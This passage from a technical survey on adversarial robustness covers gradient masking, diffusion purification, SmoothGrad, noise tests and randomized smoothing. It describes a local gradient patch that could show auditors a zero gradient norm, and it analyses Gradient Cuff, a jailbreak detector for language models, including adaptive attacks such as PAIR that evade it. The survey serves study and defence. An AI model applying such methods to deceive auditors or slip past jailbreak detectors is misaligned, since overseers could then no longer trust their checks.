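Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, where PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, the advantage almost disappeared. The reward-trained network had 15.8% accuracy and the ordinary one 13.4%. The two networks also had nearly the same accuracy under the Square Attack and AutoAttack's main PGD variant, APGD-CE. Zou and colleagues give a limit of 7.0 for AutoAttack without naming the norm, so the AutoAttack results are not directly comparable with the 56% under $\ell_2$ PGD. The transfer test, which reduced the reward-trained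 network's accuracy to 8.3%, is clearer because it used the same limit as the $\ell_2$ PGD attack.

The attack may also have worked poorly on some ordinary networks. A pretrained ResNet-18 with no defence kept 67.6% accuracy under PGD at the perturbation limit of 7, while its reward-trained counterpart kept 65.1%. A perturbation this large should fool an undefended network almost every time, so a failed attack is a more likely explanation than Zou and colleagues' suggestion that deeper networks learn smoother functions.

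Zou and colleagues agree that adversarial examples remain, but see gradient disruption as a useful extra layer of defence. They argue that it makes standard attacks harder, while adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the data. On CIFAR-10, combining the two did better than adversarial training alone under APGD-CE (36.3% against 24.9%), the Square Attack (32.4% against 19.6%) and examples transferred from the ordinary network (30.9% against 9.5%).

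Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is not more robust just because its adversarial examples take ten times as long to find. By this stricter standard, the reward-trained network has gained almost no robustness, particularly since an attacker can avoid its gradients by training an ordinary network. The added difficulty may still deter an attacker who knows only standard PGD, but it does not lower adversarial risk.

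The combined model's results under the Square Attack suggest some real improvement, since that attack uses no gradients and disrupted gradients therefore cannot explain the gain. The amount of training may be part of the reason. Zou and colleagues trained with rewards for 2,000 passes through the data and with ordinary supervised learning for 100. The advantage was smaller on harder data. On CIFAR-100, the combination scored 18.0% under APGD-CE, slightly below the 19.0% for adversarial training alone.

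### When the software computes the wrong gradient

The problem in the cases so far lies mostly in the model, but with diffusion-based purification, much of it was in the code researchers used to test the defence. This defence adds random noise to an image to drown out any adversarial change. It then removes the noise in many small steps, using a diffusion model trained to turn noise into realistic images, and classifies the result.

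Differentiating through all these steps takes a lot of memory. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), most earlier papers therefore treated BPDA as the strongest available attack. But the identity function is a poor substitute for a diffusion model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that diffusion-based purifiers alter even clean images considerably, whereas blurring and JPEG compression leave them almost unchanged.

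The original evaluation of DiffPure, a well-known purifier, used the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient with a numerical solver and depends on that solver's accuracy. Later researchers saved memory by recomputing intermediate steps during the backward pass, but *ADBM* (2024) found these later tests insufficient.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, traced the problem to several faults in earlier code:

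- Rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass.
- Attacks averaged the gradient over too few random draws, which left it noisy.
- Some purifiers use the original image to guide each denoising step, but the code ignored this influence.

The missing guidance matters most for newer purifiers that start from pure noise. In these purifiers, the input image affects the result only through the guidance, so code that omits the guidance when computing gradients would give an input gradient of zero, even though the defence does respond to its input.

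Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients and made the test stricter. Earlier studies usually purified the final adversarial image once, while the new test counted an attack as successful if any of several random purifications led to an error. With both changes, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. Some of that drop comes from the stricter test, but AutoAttack with the corrected gradients also did much better than earlier attacks when the image was purified only once.

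They then defeated the defence almost completely with smooth changes spread across neighbouring pixels. These changes do not stay within the usual norm limits, so the result is not directly comparable with the earlier accuracy figures. *TARO* (2026) confirms that this attack reduces two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, though it reports that its own purifier is substantially more robust.

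### Training a model to show chosen gradients

A developer could also shape a model's gradients on purpose. Related work on explanations shows that what a model appears to rely on can change while its predictions stay nearly the same. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) fine-tuned image classifiers to keep their predictions when irrelevant regions, such as the sky behind a camel, were erased. The tuned models closely matched the originals' predictions but gave more accurate maps of the important regions. The researchers wanted to make explanations more faithful, and they produced the maps by erasing parts of the image, not by measuring gradient norms.

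For gradients, simple mathematics shows how much freedom a developer has. Suppose the logit margin at an image $x_0$ is 1 and its gradient $v$ has length 2. Within a tiny ball of radius 0.01 around the image, subtract

$$v \cdot (x - x_0)$$

from the margin, and let this correction fade smoothly to zero at the edge of the ball. At $x_0$ the correction is zero, so the margin stays at 1, but the gradient there becomes zero. The margin changes by at most 0.02 anywhere, and outside the ball it does not change at all. If the decision boundary was 0.5 away before, it is still 0.5 away.

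A developer who knew which images an auditor would test could repeat this at each one and report an average gradient norm of zero. They could also produce any other gradient by choosing a different correction. Such a patch is easy to miss when gradients are measured only at the image itself, but it does not affect gradients more than 0.01 away, so adding even a little random noise to the image before measuring would usually reveal it.

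## Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input

Averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of an image reduces the effect of a flat patch around the image, but it can also hide real steepness. Large gradients that point in opposite directions at different copies cancel in the average, even when the decision boundary is very close to the image.

### The SmoothGrad procedure

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed the best-known averaging method to make saliency maps easier to read. A map of the raw gradient usually looks speckled, with bright pixels scattered over areas that seem irrelevant to a person. SmoothGrad has four steps:

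1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$, usually as a percentage of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values.
2. Make $n$ copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise to every value in each copy.
3. Compute the gradient of the class score at each copy.
4. Average the gradients.

As a formula, for a score $f$ and noise vectors $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$, the result is

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \delta_i).$$

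On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, noise of 10–20% gave maps that were clear but still followed the structure of the image, though the best level varied between images. Beyond 50 samples, the maps hardly changed. Smilkov and colleagues chose these settings by eye because there was no agreed measure of a map's quality. They also recommend capping the largest values before converting them to colours, since a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the map almost black. Readers can therefore infer little about the length of the gradient from the brightness of a finished map.

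Smilkov and colleagues conjecture that the speckle comes from "essentially meaningless local variations" in the derivatives. To illustrate, they followed the derivatives for one pixel along a short path from an image to a slightly noisy copy. The derivatives changed greatly, although the two images looked identical and the network classified every image on the path correctly. They present this explanation as plausible but needing more evidence, and suggest that noise might instead sharpen maps by affecting some textures more than others.

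The path ran in a random direction, and even a fragile network usually gives the same label after a small random change to the input, because few directions lead quickly to the decision boundary. Correct labels along this path therefore don't show that the variation in the gradient is harmless.

Ross and Doshi-Velez interpret noisy maps differently, suggesting that the need for smoothing may itself be a symptom of adversarial vulnerability and overfitting. Many attacks use the raw gradient, so smoothing away gradients in background pixels may hide the model's sensitivity to those pixels. Their gradient penalty changes the model so that its raw gradients become smoother, whereas SmoothGrad changes only the measurement.

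### The gradient of a different model

SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a different function. Keep the noise vectors fixed and average the model's outputs over the noisy copies:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x+\delta_i).$$

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so differentiating this average gives the SmoothGrad formula. As $n$ grows, the average output approaches

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x+\delta)],$$

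where $\delta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. This function is the smoothed model. If the base model $f$ has no jumps and its slopes are bounded, SmoothGrad approaches the gradient of $f_\sigma$.

A second formula for this gradient uses only the model's outputs. Write $a = x + \delta$ for the noisy copy and $p$ for the density of the noise, so that

$$f_\sigma(x) = \int f(a)\,p(a-x)\,da.$$

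Now $x$ appears only inside $p$. For Gaussian noise, the derivative of $p(a-x)$ with respect to $x$ is $p(a-x)\,(a-x)/\sigma^2$, which gives

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\delta\, f(x+\delta)].$$

This result is a form of Stein's lemma. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) use it to prove that SmoothGrad agrees, in the limit of many samples, with a method that fits a linear function to the model's outputs on noisy copies of the input. They also prove that nearby inputs have similar smoothed gradients, and call this property robustness. Robustness in this sense describes the explanation, and the predicted label can still change between nearby inputs.

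The two formulas give different answers when the base model has jumps. Suppose a model outputs 1 for positive inputs and 0 for the rest. Its gradient is zero at every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad gives zero. But the smoothed model rises gradually from 0 to 1, and the second formula correctly gives its slope at the jump, which is 2.66 at $\sigma = 0.15$. So when rounding has set gradients to zero, as in Goodfellow's staircase, averaging the outputs can recover a useful slope but SmoothGrad does not.

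### A ceiling that depends only on the noise

If the output is a probability, the smoothed gradient cannot exceed a fixed length. To find that length, take any direction $u$ of length 1. The noise along $u$ is $\sigma s$, where $s$ is a standard normal variable, so by the second formula the slope of the smoothed model in that direction is

$$u\cdot\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\,[s\, f(x+\delta)].$$

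Since $f$ lies between 0 and 1, this is largest when $f$ is 1 wherever $s$ is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. The slope is then

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\int_0^\infty s\,\frac{e^{-s^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,ds = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx \frac{0.4}{\sigma}.$$

The derivation uses nothing about the base model except the range of its output. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that one can smooth any base model as a black box. The certified radius, a distance within which the smoothed model provably keeps its label, depends on the same limit on that model's slope.

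At $\sigma = 0.15$ the ceiling is 2.66. A model reaches it when the probability jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and the input lies exactly on that boundary. Since the most fragile input possible has a smoothed gradient of 2.66, a smoothed probability gradient below that figure is no evidence that the base model is robust. Doubling the noise level halves the ceiling without changing the base model.

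*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) derives the same ceiling for $\sigma = 1$ and shows that it is lower if the base model's slope is limited. Some papers give a ceiling twice as high, $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, which is also valid for probabilities but, unlike the lower one, is not attainable. *GREAT Score* (2023) states it for outputs between 0 and 1. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves it assuming only that the output's absolute value is at most 1, which allows outputs between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide.

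The 2019 paper also proves a tighter limit that depends on the smoothed probability $p$ at the input. This limit equals the ceiling only at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.99$ it is 15 times lower, or 0.18 for $\sigma = 0.15$. A small smoothed gradient can therefore occur simply because the model is confident on most noisy copies.

Smoothing reduces one distortion described in an earlier section. For the two-class model with an input 0.1 from the boundary, raising the logit scale $k$ from 10 to 1000 cut the probability gradient from 1.97 to practically zero. With noise of 0.15, the exact smoothed gradient is 1.59 at $k = 10$ and 2.13 at $k = 1000$, because some noisy copies land on the steep part of the curve near the boundary. At $k = 1000$, that part is so narrow that a sample of 50 copies may miss it.

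The smoothed gradient of a logit, unlike that of a probability, has no upper bound, because logits can take any value. If a logit is a linear function with gradient $w$, every noisy copy also has gradient $w$, so smoothing leaves the gradient unchanged. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies their smoothed gradient by 100. Anyone reporting a smoothed gradient should therefore say whether they differentiated a probability or a logit.

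### A fragile model with almost no smoothed gradient

Take a model with one input whose score is

$$f(x) = 0.2 + 0.3\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi x}{0.05}\right),$$

and suppose that the predicted label changes when the score falls below zero. At $x = 0$ the score is 0.2. It reaches zero where the sine equals $-2/3$, which first happens at $x = -0.0058$. The raw gradient at $x = 0$ is $0.3 \times 2\pi/0.05 = 37.7$, so the first-order estimate of the distance is $0.2/37.7 = 0.0053$, close to the true value.

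Averaging $\sin(kx)$ over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ leaves its wavelength unchanged but multiplies its height by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$. Here $k = 2\pi/0.05 = 125.7$, and at $\sigma = 0.15$ the factor is about $10^{-77}$. The smoothed model's score is therefore almost exactly 0.2 everywhere. Its gradient is practically zero and its label never changes, while the base model's label changes within 0.006 of the input.

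With a finite number of samples, SmoothGrad does not actually return zero. Each noisy copy has gradient $37.7\cos(k\delta)$. The noise covers many wavelengths, so the cosine is equally likely to be at any point in its cycle, and its mean square is $1/2$. One sampled gradient therefore has a standard deviation of $37.7/\sqrt{2} = 26.7$, and the average of 50 has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{26.7}{\sqrt{50}} = 3.8.$$

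A typical 50-sample reading thus has a magnitude of about 3.8, all of it sampling error. Dividing the score by this reading gives a distance of 0.053, nine times the true distance. With 5,000 samples, the reading drops to about 0.4 and the estimated distance rises to 0.5. Taking more samples therefore makes the estimate more accurate for the smoothed model but less accurate for the base model.

The table shows how these figures change with the noise level. The last column is the square root of the average squared gradient.

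| Noise level $\sigma$ | Exact smoothed gradient | Typical 50-sample reading | Root-mean-square gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7 | 37.7 | 37.7 |
| 0.005 | 30.9 | 31.0 | 32.1 |
| 0.01 | 17.1 | 17.4 | 27.2 |
| 0.02 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 26.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000001 | 3.8 | 26.7 |
| 0.15 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁶ | 3.8 | 26.7 |

### Sampling error in many dimensions

The formula for stochastic gradients in the previous section applies here too, except that averaging $n$ samples divides the total variance $V$ of a single gradient by $n$:

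$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|_2^2 = \|\nabla f_\sigma\|_2^2 + \frac{V}{n}.$$

In that section's CIFAR-10 example, where the true length is 1 and $V$ is 7.7, a 50-sample reading is about 1.07. Inception v3 takes 299-by-299-pixel colour images, which have 268,203 values. With the same true length and variation per coordinate, $V$ is 671 and the 50-sample reading is about 3.8.

To remove this bias from the squared length, one can split the samples into two independent halves, average the gradients in each half, and take the dot product of the two averages. Because the errors in the two halves are independent, the expected value of the dot product is exactly $\|\nabla f_\sigma\|_2^2$. A result near or below zero means that the samples contain little evidence of a nonzero smoothed gradient.

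Agarwal and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows with the square of the ratio between the largest gradient and the accepted error. Reducing the error tenfold thus takes 100 times as many samples. In their experiments, SmoothGrad needed far fewer samples than the theory required. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that the map for an image of a dog stopped changing visibly at around 50 to 70 samples. But a map's length can still contain a large sampling error after the map stops changing visibly, because small errors in many pixels add up.

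### Averages that do not cancel

One can instead measure the gradient's length at each noisy copy and average the lengths, so that opposite gradients don't cancel. In the sine example, the average length at $\sigma = 0.15$ is $37.7 \times 2/\pi = 24.0$, although the length of the average gradient is practically zero.

SmoothGrad-Squared, a variant for saliency maps, squares each component of the gradient before averaging. Adding up its map over all the pixels gives the average squared length, whose square root is the last column of the table. The three quantities always have the same order:

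$$\|\mathbb{E}\,\nabla f\| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

If a report gives only "the average gradient norm under noise", the phrase could refer to any of these quantities. In the sine example, they range from practically zero to 26.7.

The larger averages can also be misleading. The rippled margin from the previous section had an average gradient magnitude of 6.4, which makes the boundary look 6.4 times closer than it is. Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.01$ removes the ripple and gives the correct slope of 1, but with 50 samples the sampling error would be about as large as the slope.

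That ripple fits Smilkov and colleagues' description of meaningless variation because it can change the margin by only 0.001, which affects the label only for inputs almost on the boundary. The sine wave in this section fits Ross and Doshi-Velez's warning because it lowers the score by up to 0.3, more than the margin of 0.2. A gradient depends on the wave's height divided by its wavelength, so neither a raw nor a smoothed gradient shows whether the variation is large enough to change the label.

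### How far away the noisy copies are

Noise that looks moderate on each pixel moves a large image a long way. If a vector has $D$ coordinates, Gaussian noise gives it a typical $\ell_2$ length of $\sigma\sqrt{D}$. For a 299 by 299 colour image with values from 0 to 1 and $\sigma = 0.15$, this is

$$0.15 \times \sqrt{268{,}203} \approx 78.$$

The length varies by only about 0.1 from copy to copy, so practically every copy is 78 units away.

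An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 can change each value by at most 0.0157, so the $\ell_2$ length of the whole change is at most $0.0157 \times \sqrt{268{,}203} \approx 8$. The noisy copies are almost ten times further from the original than that. They also break the limit on individual values. Each noisy value has about an 8% chance of staying within 4/255 of the original, and the chance that all 268,203 values do so is effectively zero, so SmoothGrad averages gradients at images the attacker cannot reach.

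Most of the noise's 78 units lie in directions that don't matter to the attacker. Along any single direction, the noise typically moves an image by only 0.15. Averaging the gradients therefore smooths the model over a short distance along the attacker's path and a much greater distance at right angles to it.

Many noisy copies are not valid images because the noise pushes some pixel values outside the allowed range. When Zhou and colleagues applied 20% noise to 1,000 ImageNet images, 12.62% of the resulting pixel values fell outside that range. Their alternative, AdaptGrad, sets the noise level separately for each pixel, adding less near the ends of the range and none at the ends. The ceiling of $0.4/\sigma$ assumes equal noise on every pixel, so it does not apply to AdaptGrad.

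The value of $\sigma$ also depends on how the software scales the image. Zhou and colleagues give an ImageNet range of −2.12 to 2.64 after preprocessing, so 15% noise corresponds to $\sigma = 0.71$ in those units instead of 0.15. This lowers the ceiling on a probability gradient from 2.66 to 0.56, even though the image and the noise are the same.

### Smoothing as a filter

Two papers from August 2025 describe these effects in terms of frequency. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) split the model's output into waves of different frequencies. A wave's frequency is how often it rises and falls as the pixel values change. Differentiating a wave multiplies its height by its frequency, so the raw gradient exaggerates rapid variation, while averaging over noisy copies suppresses it. Together they act as a band-pass filter,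 which favours a middle range of frequencies.

For Gaussian noise and frequency $\omega$, SmoothGrad multiplies each wave's height by

$$2\pi\omega\, e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}.$$

This factor is largest at a wavelength of $2\pi\sigma$, which is 0.94 when $\sigma = 0.15$. At that setting, SmoothGrad therefore responds most to variation over nearly the full range of pixel values and barely responds to the sine wave, whose wavelength is 0.05.

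Mehrpanah and colleagues show that maps for the same ImageNet image and ResNet-50 can look quite different at different noise levels, and prove that SmoothGrad-Squared maps can contradict one another as $\sigma$ changes. To address this, they propose either choosing the noise level whose filter best matches the frequencies in the model or averaging the maps over many noise levels. They test both remedies by inserting and deleting pixels in order of importance, which checks an explanation but does not locate the decision boundary.

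Their formula for SmoothGrad-Squared also suppresses high frequencies. The sine example contradicts this, because its root-mean-square gradient stays at 26.7 at any noise level. Squared values cannot cancel, so the band-pass description fits the plain average of the gradients but not the average of their squares.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, ask how far a smoothed explanation departs from the original model. They define the explanation gap as

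$$\int \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla\tilde f(x)\|_2^2\,dx,$$

where $\tilde f$ is the substitute model that the explanation really describes. The raw gradient has no gap. In the sine example at $\sigma = 0.15$, the substitute's gradient is practically zero, so the gap includes the whole of the original gradient.

For real networks, they use a proxy. They measure how much smoothing changes the level of fine detail in a map across the width and height of the image. SmoothGrad lowered this detail by 27% for a small ReLU network trained on ten ImageNet classes, but by only about 3% for a version with smooth activation functions. The drop was 6% for a pretrained ResNet-50 and less than 1% for a vision transformer.

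These small changes do not show that smoothing preserved the length of the gradient. Before measuring detail, Mehrpanah and colleagues replace gradient values with their ranks, which discards magnitude. Dividing every gradient by ten would leave the proxy unchanged but make the first-order distance ten times larger.

The smooth activation also reduced the detail in the raw gradient by almost half without any averaging over noise, so the clearer map describes the model that people use. But Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) show in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* that a clearer map is still not evidence of robustness. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a blurring layer inside the network, measuring accuracy under PGD and the instability of raw-gradient maps relative to changes in the logits.

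| Data set | Training | PGD accuracy | Map instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 9.5% | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 67.7% | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial with blurring | 66.8% | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 4.8% | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 54.3% | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial with blurring | 53.9% | 2.54 |

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, adversarial training made the network much harder to attack but made its maps less stable by this measure. Blurring removed most of the instability but hardly changed the accuracy under attack. Judging robustness by the stability of the maps would therefore have favored the ordinary network, even though PGD defeated it on most images.

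### Boundary plots with a smoothed axis

Some researchers use smoothed gradients to plot the decision boundary. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, put a filter modelled on the retina in front of image classifiers. To see how it affects the boundary, they plotted the predicted label over a square slice of input space centred on each image. The horizontal axis was the average gradient over ten noisy copies of the image ($\sigma = 0.02$), and the vertical axis was the component of the raw gradient orthogonal to that average. They say that averaging removes "local non-informative noise" and makes the gradient more representative.

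The images are greyscale with 32 by 32 pixels, so the noisy copies are about $0.02 \times 32 = 0.64$ units from the input. The plot extends only 0.4 units from the centre along each axis, so its horizontal direction comes from gradients measured outside the plot. Ten samples are also very few. In the sine example at this noise level, a ten-sample average has a sampling error of 8.4, while the exact smoothed gradient is 1.6.

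In these plots, only the network trained with the retinal filter had a circle-like boundary around the image. Yue and colleagues connect this shape with robustness, but a closed boundary inside the square means the label changes in every plotted direction. For the adversarially trained network, the correct label filled the whole square, so its boundary was further away in this plane.

The plots also leave out the filter, because Yue and colleagues filtered each image before moving the result around the square, whereas an attacker changes the image before it reaches the filter. Their main accuracy tests have a similar weakness, because they computed the attacks on the classifier alone and applied the filter afterwards. When they rewrote the filter so that gradients could pass through it, FGSM and PGD succeeded, and the circular boundary they had offered as an explanation for the robustness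 disappeared. They conclude that the filter probably masks the true gradient.

### Scoring prompts by an estimated gradient

*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) uses a similar estimate to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a language model answer a request it would normally refuse. It defines a prompt's refusal loss as the probability that the model does not refuse, and estimates this by generating ten responses and counting those without a typical refusal phrase.

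This count has no computable gradient, so the method estimates one from outputs. It represents the prompt as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word), and adds the same random vector to all of them. With $f$ as the estimated refusal loss, $e$ as the original vectors and $u_i$ as standard Gaussian noise, the estimate is

$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{f(e + 0.02\,u_i) - f(e)}{0.02}\,u_i.$$

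The expected value of each term is the smoothed gradient at $\sigma = 0.02$, by the output formula above. Gradient Cuff first rejects a prompt if the model refuses it more than half the time. It then rejects any remaining prompt whose $g$ is longer than a threshold. Hu and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector rejects about 5% of harmless prompts in a validation set. Checking one prompt takes up to 110 responses.

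Across six kinds of jailbreak, the second step raised the share of rejected attacks from 69.8% to 88.3% on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and from 29.6% to 74.3% on Vicuna-7B. Rejections of harmless test prompts also rose, from 1.2% to 2.2% on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and from 0.8% to 3.4% on Vicuna-7B. The score clearly helps identify these attacks, but its usefulness may depend little on the slope of the refusal loss.

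The reason is sampling error. The refusal loss lies between 0 and 1, so the exact smoothed gradient has length at most $0.4/0.02 = 20$, or 200 after adding ten terms. These models use vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a random vector $u_i$ has length 64. If one response in ten changes between the original prompt and a noisy copy, that copy alone contributes a vector of length $(0.1/0.02) \times 64 = 320$.

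Suppose a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time whatever noise one adds. The true gradient is zero, but each set of ten responses contains a different number of refusals by chance, so the estimated gradient has a typical length of about 2,070. For a harmless prompt that the model never refuses, the estimate is zero. A large score may therefore mean only that the model sometimes refuses the prompt and sometimes answers it. One could test this by measuring the refusal rate over all 110 responses and choosing a threshold on that rate with the same share of false alarms. Hu and colleagues' comparison without the second step keeps the 50% cut-off, so it does not separate the two explanations.

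An attacker can also aim for a low score. Hu and colleagues adapted three attacks to the detector. For five of the six combinations of attack and model, the share of rejected prompts changed by about five percentage points or less. For PAIR, which uses another language model to keep rewriting the prompt, the share fell from 69.4% to 35.6% on Vicuna.

Other researchers have since tested Gradient Cuff. *SoK* (2025) compares it with other defences against jailbreaks, and *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) reports that its protection against combined attacks differed sharply between language models.

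## Noise tests, certified smoothing and smoothed gradients in attacks

Noise has uses in robustness work besides averaging gradients. A tester can add it to an image and count how often the label changes. A developer can build a classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, and prove that small perturbations cannot change the result. An attacker can use noise to find an attack direction that is not apparent from a single gradient.

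### Why noise rarely crosses a nearby boundary

Suppose an input lies a distance $r$ from a flat decision boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the label. For Gaussian noise, this part has standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. A noisy copy therefore crosses the boundary with probability

$$\Phi(-r/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

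At $r = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.15$, this is about $1.3 \times 10^{-11}$, so a tester would need some 77 billion noisy copies to expect one label change. The noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image is typically 8.3 units long, eight times the distance to the boundary, but nearly all of that length runs parallel to the boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows that a linear classifier's robustness to random noise is $\sqrt{d}$ times its adversarial robustness, where $d$ is the number of input values. The factor is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

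Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, measured the same gap on trained networks. They split three small image data sets into two-class problems and trained a network on each. For every image, they moved in a straight line along the loss gradient and recorded the length of the smallest perturbation that changed the label. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was 2, 5 or 10 times that length, and counted the image as vulnerable to noise if any of them changed its label. They also tested two pretrained ImageNet networks at the largest radius. The table gives results on test images. The noise columns cover only images whose label the attack had changed.

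| Data set | Fooled by the attack | Noise, 2 times | Noise, 5 times | Noise, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

For a flat boundary at distance $\epsilon$ and noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\delta$, Sutton and colleagues prove that one sample crosses with probability at most

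$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

For CIFAR-10 at ten times the attack's length, this probability is about $10^{-7}$, so 2,000 samples should fool at most 0.02% of images, but the measured figure is 40.57%. A flat boundary explains why noise is so much weaker than an attack, but not how often noise succeeds. The attack searched along only one line, so the nearest boundary point may be closer than the one it found. If the true distance were half as long, the flat-boundary model would predict success on more than 99% of images. Paiton and colleagues' finding that an ordinary network's boundary is close in many directions could also explain some of the gap.

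The exponential decline in the formula depends on how the noise scales. Sutton and colleagues hold the noise's total length at a fixed multiple of the boundary distance, so a shrinking share of it points toward the boundary as the dimension grows. If a tester fixes $\sigma$ instead, the total length grows with the dimension and the probability of crossing a flat boundary stays the same. With $\sigma = r$, that probability is 16%. But noise that strong may also obscure the image, and the label can then change for reasons unrelated to the nearest boundary.

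Sutton and colleagues trace the problem to the gap between the data and the boundary. In one of their models, each class fills half a ball, and the two flat faces lie on either side of the boundary. With any fixed gap between the faces, the chance that noise changes a label shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows. This doesn't happen when the faces touch, because typical inputs then lie so close to the boundary that even the small part of the noise pointing towards it is enough to change the label. Noise therefore detects fragility best in classifiers whose boundary almost touches the data. Training on noisy images hardly reduced the success of attacks on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy considerably.

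### Between random noise and a chosen attack

Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, studied perturbations between these extremes. The method takes the direction $v$ of a successful attack, scaled to length 1, and draws noise with a bias towards it:

$$\xi = \kappa v + z,$$

where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. It then rescales $\xi$ to the size of the original attack and checks the label. At $\kappa = 0$ the direction is random, while a very large $\kappa$ reproduces the attack.

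Rossolini applied this to 2,000 ImageNet images and four networks, with 256 samples per image. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255. DN is Rossolini's own attack, which looks for directions surrounded by other perturbations that also cause errors.

| Attack | Success of the attack itself | Errors at $\kappa \approx 20$ | $\kappa$ needed for 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
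| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 1.5% | 244 |
| FGSM | 92.9% | 9.4% | 52 |
| DN | 99.0% | 10.6% | 41 |

PGD finds adversarial examples for the most images, but they stop causing errors with the least added noise. FGSM finds fewer adversarial examples, and they lie in wider regions of misclassified inputs. Networks can therefore rank differently by PGD success than by errors under noise.

Rossolini proposes $\kappa = d^{1/4}$, about 20 for ImageNet, as a level still close to uniform noise, because the shift is short compared with the whole noise vector. Measured along $v$, however, it is far from uniform. Unbiased noise has a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, so it would reach a shift of 20 with a probability of less than $10^{-80}$. The error rates in the middle column are therefore useful for comparing attacks, but they are not estimates of how often real noise would cause an error. In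 a separate test on a ResNet-50, even 700,000 random perturbations per image found far fewer errors than the attacks, except at large perturbation limits.

A noise test is the right one when the perturbations really are random. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give sensor noise, lighting shifts and transmission faults as examples, and argue that worst-case robustness is too pessimistic for such cases. Model confidence may also help identify the images at risk in these cases. Rossolini found that with only a slight bias towards the attack ($\kappa = 5$), the images at high risk were mostly ones the network had classified with low confidence, but at $\kappa = 50$ many confidently classified images were also at risk.

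### A classifier that votes over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns robustness to noise into a guarantee against attacks by changing the classifier. The base model labels many noisy copies of the input, and the smoothed model returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the winning label has a share $p$ of the votes, and $p$ is above one half, no perturbation shorter than

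$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in $\ell_2$ length can change the smoothed model's label. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28 and the certified radius is about 0.32. At $p = 0.99$ it is 0.58.

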